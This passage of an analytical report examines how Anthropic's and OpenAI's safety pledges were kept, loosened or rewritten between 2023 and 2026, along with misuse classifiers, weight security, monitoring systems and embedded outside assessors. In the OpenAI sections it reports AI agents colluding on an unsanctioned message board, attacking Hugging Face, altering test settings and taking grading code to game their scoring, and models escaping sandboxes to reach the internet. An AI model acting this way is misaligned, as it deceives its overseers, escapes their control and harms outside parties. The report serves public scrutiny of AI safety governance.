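Anthropic also promised that, by the time it reached level 3, staff would have an anonymous way to report breaches. Staff can now report to the officer or to an executive who does not work under the officer, and a board member receives complaints about the officer. In early 2026 Anthropic added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The company has to tell the board about the reports every quarter but does not have to tell the public.

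In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed four lapses, which Anthropic (2026) still lists in its public log of changes:

- It finished its latest round of tests three days late.
- It replaced the tasks that tested for autonomy without first amending the policy, which the old wording arguably required.
- Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
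- The tests in one area were not designed to give the sixfold margin.

Outsiders could not have found most of these lapses on their own. The weak tests matter more than the three-day delay, which was minor, because a promise to pause works only if the tests detect the danger, and tests that understate a model's ability can miss it. Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk.

Anthropic relaxed two of the rules it had failed to meet. The new version of the policy extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the fixed sixfold margin. Anthropic had a reasonable case for both changes, since its teams had been rushing tests to meet the schedule and nobody knew how to measure such a margin with confidence. But the changes also showed how easily the company could adjust rules it had written for itself.

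### Level 3 in May 2025

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards, the first time it had used them. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) shows that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tasks that stand in for weapons work, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Opus 4 also behaved more worryingly when experts tried to misuse it, and some outside testers reported that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tried. According to Lovely, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Time that someone might be able to use it to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu.

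Anthropic activated the safeguards because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though it had no proof that the model had done so. It had started preparing the safeguards before it knew whether the model would need them. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, stayed at level 2.

The main new safeguard against misuse was classifiers that checked both users' requests and Claude's answers and blocked dangerous ones. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also added slower monitoring after the fact, rewards for outsiders who found ways around the classifiers, and a procedure for fixing those weaknesses within days or weeks. To protect the model's weights, it required two people to authorize sensitive access and limited how fast data could leave its systems. Because the weights of a large model take up so much data, this limit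 meant a thief would need a long time to copy them out.

There is fairly good evidence that the pledge caused some of this. Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who later led the rewriting of the policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that researchers gave priority to the classifiers largely because of the policy, and that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like it. The work needed many departments with other priorities, and the policy gave the officer a reason to insist. Karnofsky helped invent this kind of policy, so he has a stake in its success. But he also doubts whether the classifiers were worth the effort and thinks the focus on protecting weights may have drawn attention away from more ordinary security work, which someone who only wanted to praise the policy would probably have left out.

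### The security requirement that changed eight days earlier

On May 14, 2025, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the level 3 security standard. The standard already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, including employees with access to the systems that process model weights. Outsiders did not know how many employees had that access.

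Anthropic argued that protection against these employees was unnecessary at level 3. It said the main danger was large numbers of people getting Claude's help with weapons, which was more likely to come from a trick that defeated the classifiers than from theft of the model's weights. It added that only a few employees could steal the weights.

This argument may be right, but the timing suggests that Anthropic also changed the standard because it could not meet the stricter reading. Karnofsky's account supports this. He writes that staff disagreed about whether level 3 was supposed to stop sophisticated employees from stealing weights, and that stopping them would have been unrealistic in the time available. He thinks Anthropic could probably have met the weaker standard even without its new limits on data leaving the company.

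The exclusion later helped Anthropic answer a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, which argued that the company was falling short of the level 3 standard. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of security, replied briefly that the May change had addressed the concerns.

Anthropic had also dropped its promise to define level 4, including detailed warning tests, before training a level 3 model. According to the policy's changelog, it did so on March 31, 2025, before the promise came due and less than two months before Opus 4 came out. Anthropic said its reason was that dangerous abilities do not fall neatly into levels. When Lovely asked about the missing definition, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". Anthropic later told him that the current policy did set thresholds for level 4, but he found that it lacked the detailed warning tests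 the company had promised.

### How the pause promise changed

Anthropic kept the central promise in some form until February 2026. The 2024 and 2025 versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* still described the promise as a public commitment. Version 3.0 (2026) removed it.

| Version | Decisive words | What could loosen the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | An "extreme emergency" |
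| 2.0 to 2.2, October 2024 to May 2025 | No training or deployment of dangerous models "unless we have implemented safety and security measures" | A rival passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | On measures that would keep risk low: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | No general promise remained |
| 3.4, July 2026 | "we would strongly consider pausing" | No general promise remained |

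Karnofsky calls the old promise "implied unilateral commitments". He regrets that the policy gave such a strong impression of them and says Anthropic is responsible for that impression. But the main text of the first version included the words "we commit to pause", and Anthropic told the British government in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that the pause was perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. The 2023 announcement gives his reading some support, because Anthropic wrote there that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training", though most readers would still have understood this as a promise to pause.

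At first, Anthropic's policy did not let it relax its commitments because of what rivals did, except in an emergency. A footnote in the 2023 version excluded other companies' language models from the baseline for measuring a model's danger, to avoid a "race to the bottom". Anthropic wrote there that a catastrophic risk from its models would not be acceptable just because other companies' models also posed one.

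There is no public record that the promise stopped a training run before Anthropic removed the promise from its policy. The company had its level 3 safeguards ready when it released Opus 4, and it rewrote the policy before reaching the levels for which it did not expect to have safeguards. The pause was therefore an absorbed pledge. The work on safeguards did change practice, and Anthropic has promised to keep or improve the level 3 protections.

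### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change when it announced version 3.0. Its tests had been much less conclusive than it had hoped. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had not settled the matter, and more powerful models come out before such trials finish. It also said that governments had moved slowly and that some of the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. It quoted a report by the research organization RAND that found that security able to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible".

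The main argument was that if one developer paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Futurism reports that Kaplan told Time "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". An executive told Time that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

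Karnofsky adds another reason, pressure inside the company that outsiders could not have seen. Leaders at Anthropic thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Everyone involved knew that declaring a threshold crossed could force the company to stop, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models had not crossed it. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

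If he is right, the promise was weakening the tests it depended on. Any commitment to pause at a threshold has this flaw when the company does its own testing, because it penalizes staff for honestly reporting that a model has crossed the threshold. One way to fix this is to have an outside body make that judgment, so that it doesn't fall to the staff who would suffer from a pause. Anthropic chose to remove the promised pause instead.

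His account also suggests that the company would not have kept the promise. He writes that he does not believe any leading AI company will unilaterally pause for long because of such a policy. Staff could still have felt the pressure he describes, since even rewriting the policy at the last moment would have been embarrassing.

Williams and Freund think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would have been costly and therefore believable as a warning, and it might have pushed governments to act. Anthropic will not have that effect by reporting that the risk is too high while it carries on. They also worry that other companies will copy Anthropic's retreat but not its new disclosures. They argue that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should press harder for regulation than it has.

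Williams and Freund were still fairly positive about the new version. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they would rather a company admit this than leave in place a promise it will not honor. Honesty is a good reason to withdraw such a promise, but it does not explain why Anthropic replaced it with so few binding commitments. Williams and Freund suggest some easy additions, such as a minimum level of staff or spending for safety goals, or a rule that the board must approve the release of models above a certain level of ability.

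### What replaced the promise

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover all publicly available models and the more dangerous of the models Anthropic uses only internally, and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous, the board and the trust must both approve the report. The first report came out with version 3.0 of the policy.

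The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it calls public but not binding. By April 2026 it had reported meeting two of them, by launching research projects on unusually strong security and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Both goals were to begin or plan work, so meeting them is weak evidence that anything became safer.

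Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could dramatically speed up AI research, and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions. In April 2026 Anthropic also let the trust demand a review at any time and veto the choice of reviewer. Anthropic promises a roughly annual outside check of whether it followed its procedures, but that check does not cover whether its models are safe.

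A highly capable model has been hard to define. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an older threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to argue in detail that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised with an earlier release. In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. It revised this definition in April and again in July.

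The July revision, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), also reduced the number of staff who must see the complete Risk Report. Previously, all employees with regular clearance could read it. Now Anthropic has to show it to at least 200 of them and can give the rest a version with minor cuts. The company wanted to protect sensitive information as it grew, but fewer employees can check whether the public version leaves out something important.

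### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, saying the model was a leap forward in hacking ability. It gave access only to selected organizations, which were to use the model to secure their software in a program called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gave the concern some support. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, although the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

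The Responsible Scaling Policy almost certainly did not require Anthropic to hold back the model. The February rewrite had removed references to cyber operations, and version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on April 2, did not add a threshold for hacking. The remaining thresholds concerned chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. Version 3.1 made clear that Anthropic could hold back a model whenever it saw fit, so the decision was consistent with the policy.

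The 2023 policy might well have required something similar. It treated hacking as a possible source of catastrophe, and its level 3 tests had to cover cybersecurity. If experts could still use a model to help cause a catastrophe, Anthropic could not release it generally, but could offer it to "a select group of vetted users" with a legitimate purpose. Project Glasswing closely resembles that arrangement. The rule would have applied to Mythos if its hacking could cause damage on the scale the policy described.

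The Mythos decision is good evidence that Anthropic was willing to delay income from a finished model, but weak evidence that its pledge worked. The policy had no threshold for hacking, so it also had no condition for ending the restriction. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the model's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic alone decided that these safeguards were sufficient.

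### Exit clauses tied to rivals

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's and later included clauses to account for rivals who proceed without safeguards. OpenAI's clause is in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

| Clause | When it applies | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
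| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult governments and publish its case as far as possible |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes, or will soon pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival develops or releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Confirm this, announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
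| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Nothing specific |

OpenAI's clause is the most demanding of the three that depend on what ordinary competitors do. If the company used it, outsiders would find out and could ask for evidence that its safeguards were still better than the rival's. Google DeepMind treats some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warns that its own use of them may depend on what others do. It could therefore hold back a safeguard without announcing an exception.

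Each company decides for itself whether its condition has been met, although it may know little about a rival's safeguards. One company's use of its clause could also trigger another's. If one developer released a dangerous model without protections, several others could lower theirs at once, and OpenAI's promise to keep stronger safeguards than the rival would require little if the rival had almost none.

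The nonprofit METR, which developed the idea of these policies with Karnofsky, had proposed a stricter exit clause in 2023. It would have required a company that went ahead because of its rivals to tell its staff, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic never invoked its own clause. Karnofsky thought that doing so would alarm nobody while the evidence was so uncertain, and would show other companies that they could drop such promises as soon as keeping them became inconvenient.

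Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic's 2026 policy reverses the default. Under the 2024 clause, the company started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. Now it promises to delay a highly capable model only if it has clear evidence of a significant lead over every competitor, or if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, and its own protections are worse. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met. That uncertainty would have been a reason to keep the safeguards under the old clause, but now it leaves the company free to continue.

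## OpenAI's promises on safety computing power and slower training, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling AI smarter than people. In August 2026 it announced that it had slowed the training of its most capable models. Both promises meant taking computing power away from other work, and OpenAI made both under the same chief executive, Sam Altman, so they are easier to compare than promises by two different companies. However, by 2026 OpenAI's models were far more dangerous and California had a law on AI safety frameworks.

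In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote computing power to safety, which was not strictly a pledge of restraint. Keeping the promise would still have slowed other projects a little, because chips running safety experiments cannot train a new product at the same time.

### The pledge of July 2023

Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, announced the pledge in the company's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Alignment means making AI systems behave as people intend. They wrote that existing methods relied on human supervision, and that people would not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Their new Superalignment team would try to build an AI roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then use a great deal of computing power to scale up its work. They aimed to solve the main technical problems within four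 years.

OpenAI promised that "over the next four years" it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem of aligning superintelligence. It did not reserve that share for its Superalignment team. Sutskever and Leike called the team their main bet but expected "many teams to contribute", so OpenAI could count work done elsewhere in the company toward the promise. Safety work on existing products such as ChatGPT was separate.

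### What 20 percent could mean

The announcement did not give the amount of computing power OpenAI had secured, and "over the next four years" can be read in several ways. The South China Morning Post reported the promise as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, and most readers probably understood it that way. But a fifth of the computing power a fast-growing company had in July 2023 soon becomes a small share of its total.

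The table uses invented numbers to show how much the readings differ. In this example, OpenAI has 100 units of computing power in the first year and triples its capacity every year.

| Year | Total capacity | 20 units spread over four years | 20 units every year | 20% of current capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 (5%) | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) |
| 2 | 300 | 5 (1.7%) | 20 (6.7%) | 60 (20%) |
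| 3 | 900 | 5 (0.6%) | 20 (2.2%) | 180 (20%) |
| 4 | 2,700 | 5 (0.19%) | 20 (0.7%) | 540 (20%) |
| Total | 4,000 | 20 | 80 | 800 |

Safety research would get 40 times as much computing power under the most demanding reading of the pledge as under the least demanding one. The words "secured to date" suggest that OpenAI did not mean the most demanding reading, but either of the other two remains possible.

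*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work, who said nobody had ever explained to the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, nobody could say OpenAI was late in providing the computing power until July 2027.

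### What the Superalignment team received

The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned two days later. OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other parts of the company.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it had never received close to 20 percent of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. The team still published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

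Leike publicly backed up part of this account, writing after he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Five of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting chips got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever stopped working with the team, and nobody else on it had enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the problem had existed from the start. If so, Sutskever's absence cannot fully explain it.

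OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike publicly and wrote that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating" its safety work. They described a plan that relied more on testing models under development and less on theoretical work about future ones. They did not say how much computing power the team had received.

The refusals are well established, because several people gave the same account and one of the team's two leaders supported part of it under his own name. The sources were anonymous, and some may have resented losing a budget dispute, but they also had a financial reason to keep quiet. OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back shares from former employees who criticized it. Altman said he had not known about that term, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was removing it.

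It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise. If it owed 20 units a year, it clearly fell behind. If it owed 20 units over four years, the team was due only a little over 4 units for its ten months, and a budget that "never came close" to 20 percent could still have been on schedule. Because OpenAI's capacity has grown, it may well have spent that smaller amount on alignment since 2024 without noticeably reducing the computing power available for other work. It has published no figures that would let anyone check.

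The pledge did not prevent OpenAI from disbanding the team announced with it. OpenAI also lost at least six safety researchers from other teams in the months before May 2024. Miles Brundage, who led a team that advised on how ready the company and the world were for very powerful AI, left in October 2024 and said OpenAI was disbanding his team too.

### The break-in and the Critical threshold

In 2026 OpenAI suspended access to a model that could work on one problem for a long time. A limited group of staff had been using it, and it had misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company built new tests and monitoring, then replayed some of the earlier incidents. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behavior, and OpenAI judged that everything they missed was minor.

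The break-in at Hugging Face that July was much more serious. METR investigated it in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring their test. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that follows OpenAI's legal structure, says the attack involved more than 17,000 actions over a weekend.

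On August 7 OpenAI announced a separate problem with Astra, a model it had not yet released. Its tests and outside experts' assessments meant that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach that level:

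- The model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- Given only a general goal, the model can devise a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish.

OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High. Astra had taken no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

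The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and delayed the model's wider release. This threshold commitment seems to have worked as its supporters hoped, which Anthropic's promise to pause never publicly did. However, if California's SB 53 covered the framework, OpenAI also had a legal reason to comply.

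### What OpenAI paused

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI disclosed a broader slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Much of the slowdown concerned reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. These tasks often involve running code or using software tools, so a model can do real damage during training.

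By late October, OpenAI had stopped five kinds of work for at least some time:

| Work | When it stopped | When it could resume |
|---|---|---|
| Running advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the Hugging Face attack | Case by case, under new controls |
| Internal work with Astra that did not meet the new security rules | August 7 | After a move to a more secure environment |
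| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Before August 18 | After two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | By August 18 | After smaller runs gave more evidence that it was safe |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of the most advanced models | After a security failure in September | October 23 |

OpenAI continued much of its work, including smaller training runs and any Astra work that met the new rules, and it moved safety research to the secure systems first. It did not announce any pause in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases but neither was stopping.

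Altman said OpenAI had also shifted a significant amount of computing power and many researchers to alignment and monitoring, according to The Deep View's summary of his interview for *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). The summary includes no figures from him, so outsiders cannot compare the shift with the 2023 pledge.

The only figure OpenAI published was for its new monitoring system, which it estimated required about 20 percent as much computing power as running the models being monitored. The match with the 2023 figure is a coincidence, since this percentage is relative to the computing power used by the monitored models, not by the whole company.

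The August 18 announcement mostly reported what OpenAI had already done. Its only commitments about the future were the hold on the largest run, the new security rules and some research plans. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not say when the slowdown had begun or when its normal pace would return. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the changes were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

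### The conditions for resuming work

Under its security conditions, OpenAI required stronger isolation for any work that ran code written by a model, and it cut riskier work off from the internet. It designed the new network controls so that breaking into one system would not be enough to get online. It also began using its own models to attack these barriers continuously in simulation.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring. It admitted that the old system had not covered every training run in which models used tools. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and every use of Astra with tools. Simple detectors first inspect activity inside the model and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators.

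The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding a concern. If it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the Hugging Face agents worked for two full days, they averaged about 350 actions an hour, so agents in a similar attack could take hundreds of actions before anyone stopped them.

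The condition for resuming the largest training run was much vaguer. OpenAI wanted to assess how smaller models behaved, validate its safeguards and gather "more evidence of alignment". It did not say which tests the models had to pass or who would decide that the evidence was sufficient, and gave no date for resuming the run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Although outsiders could in principle check whether a research system had an internet connection, they could not tell whether the evidence of alignment was good enough, because OpenAI had published no standard for it.

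Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework at the same time. OpenAI announced the rewrite after applying its threshold, whereas Anthropic had rewritten its policy before reaching the levels it feared it could not handle. The framework was written largely in 2023 and focused too little on dangers during training, so there were good reasons to change it. But OpenAI could also use a rewrite to loosen the next threshold before a model reached it.

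OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still working on a framework to make it routine.

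### Astra's release and the second pause

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra in early September, about a month after pausing some of the work on it. Outsiders would need OpenAI's internal schedule to tell how much the threshold delayed the release.

Around the same week, Altman told staff at a company meeting that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause or slowdown with other AI companies, though he warned that some might refuse. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) relays these remarks from a Bloomberg report. Days later, Altman publicly supported "pacing" AI development, echoing Anthropic's Dario Amodei (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026).

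Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and that OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The August rules were supposed to prevent this kind of escape.

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on October 23, after barring internet access during frontier model training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the company built an offline environment and had its strongest models attack it. The models found ways to break out of hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to contain them), reach the internet by new routes, and communicate between tasks that should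 have been isolated.

The second pause is better evidence of restraint than the first. If it began soon after the September failure, it lasted at least three weeks. It also led to a lasting restriction that inconveniences researchers, who can no longer let a model in training look things up online.

OpenAI continued to train new models and had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November. On December 1, the UK government's AI Security Institute published tests of that model and GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. In every completed run, each model broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without help, although the testers had not planted any weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts cost a median of $168 each. The institute ran the tests with safeguards switched off and nobody defending the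 network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.

The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. OpenAI therefore probably did not exaggerate Astra's abilities in August to justify a delay it wanted for other reasons. The finding also means that the public is now using models capable enough to require effective safeguards, and tests run with those safeguards off cannot show whether they work.

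### Whether OpenAI was short of chips

A company that lacked the chips for a large training run could avoid embarrassment by calling the delay a safety measure. OpenAI was short of computing power in September. Siddiqui reports that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200 plan, to protect capacity for existing subscribers using Astra.

The order of events is evidence against a chip shortage as the main reason for the pauses. OpenAI paused code execution in July and some Astra work on August 7, before it limited subscriptions following Astra's release. It resumed paused work as each project met the security rules, and a company rationing chips would be unlikely to choose projects that way. It also added a monitoring system that uses a lot of computing power, so the safety measures may have contributed to the shortage.

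A shortage fits the hold on the largest run better. That run would presumably have needed the most chips, and its hold had the vaguest conditions and no end date. OpenAI's computing logs could help settle the matter. If the chips reserved for the run went to ChatGPT customers, the shortage was probably a large part of the reason. If they went to alignment experiments, OpenAI's account would be much stronger. The shortage and safety concerns could both have contributed, because a company is more willing to delay a run for safety when it would struggle to start the run anyway.

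Skeptics have suggested other motives. One view in the forum discussion *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now* was that the company wanted an excuse for disappointing finances. TechSpot wondered whether OpenAI was responding to Senator Bernie Sanders, who on August 10 threatened Senate action against AI companies that did not slow down. But on August 18, Forlini (2026) described the two-week pause in the past tense in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. If the pause was over by then, it had started by August 4, nearly a week before the threat. Sanders therefore probably did not cause the pause, though he may have influenced OpenAI's decision to publicize the slowdown.

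Self-interest is a more serious rival explanation. According to OpenAI, on July 19 five agents ran commands on its research computers, changed test settings and took private grading code. Any company would try to stop that, with or without a public promise, and a model that cheats on its tests also learns the wrong behavior from training. OpenAI would therefore probably have done much of the new security work anyway. The hold on the largest training run went further, because OpenAI wanted evidence about the model's behavior as well as a secure place to train it.

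### Why safety work got more resources in 2026

In 2023 OpenAI publicly promised computing power to its Superalignment team but did not give the team control over chips. The team's leaders had to request computing power every quarter, in competition with teams building products that would earn money, and those teams lost nothing when OpenAI refused a request.

In August 2026 OpenAI did not let work with advanced models continue until that work met the security rules, so researchers who wanted their projects back had a reason to help with the safety work. Refusing to spend on monitoring would have delayed the company's most valuable training runs. Staff in several departments had the authority to stop work under the 2026 rules, whereas nobody had enforced the percentage of computing power promised in 2023.

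Fear may explain the difference just as well as the rules do. In 2023 superhuman AI was a hypothetical danger, and by August 2026 OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. Altman told Heath that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios. A fairer comparison will be possible when OpenAI has gone a year or two without a serious incident and must decide whether to keep paying for the monitoring.

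### The embedded assessors

Nearly all the evidence for the slowdown comes from OpenAI itself. On September 12, after Anthropic had made a similar promise, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Evaluators with this access are called embedded evaluators. The testing organization Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that they could catch problems that tests of a finished model would miss. The Hugging Face attack, for example, came from a model still in development.

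On November 16 OpenAI announced four outside assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a different task:

| Assessor | Task | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second study of monitoring is planned |
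| Transluce | Review OpenAI's internal tests of alignment | Six weeks from early December, without pay |
| Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

The publication terms are better than those OpenAI recently imposed. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report before publication. In November, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* stated that Transluce has editorial control of its report. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information, but Transluce can tell readers if the cuts significantly affected its conclusions. Transluce will list the access it requested but did not get, and will give an uncut version of the report to a safety committee of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

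Apollo has similar rights. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's freedom to explain its own limits publicly as essential. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but may not object to a finding simply because it is unfavorable.

Other terms restrict what Transluce and Apollo can publish. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, the kind that caused the trouble in July. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently. For instance, if an employee told Apollo that a paused run had secretly continued, and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say that OpenAI had refused to confirm something. It could not report the claim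 itself without other proof.

The access also falls short of what Altman promised, and Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which might well deter an employee with a serious complaint.

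OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Mowshowitz thinks the program may satisfy the White House Accord of 2026 but not Altman's promise. He still welcomed the program because OpenAI chose credible organizations and nobody had forced the company to act. The first phase could lead to fuller access, and Transluce and OpenAI have agreed that they intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027. As of early December, OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise as he worded it.

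Even with full access to the agreed subjects, the assessors would not verify the slowdown. They are studying how models behave and whether OpenAI's tests and monitors catch problems. None of their published tasks includes checking when training runs stopped, where the chips went, or whether OpenAI had already planned the delays.

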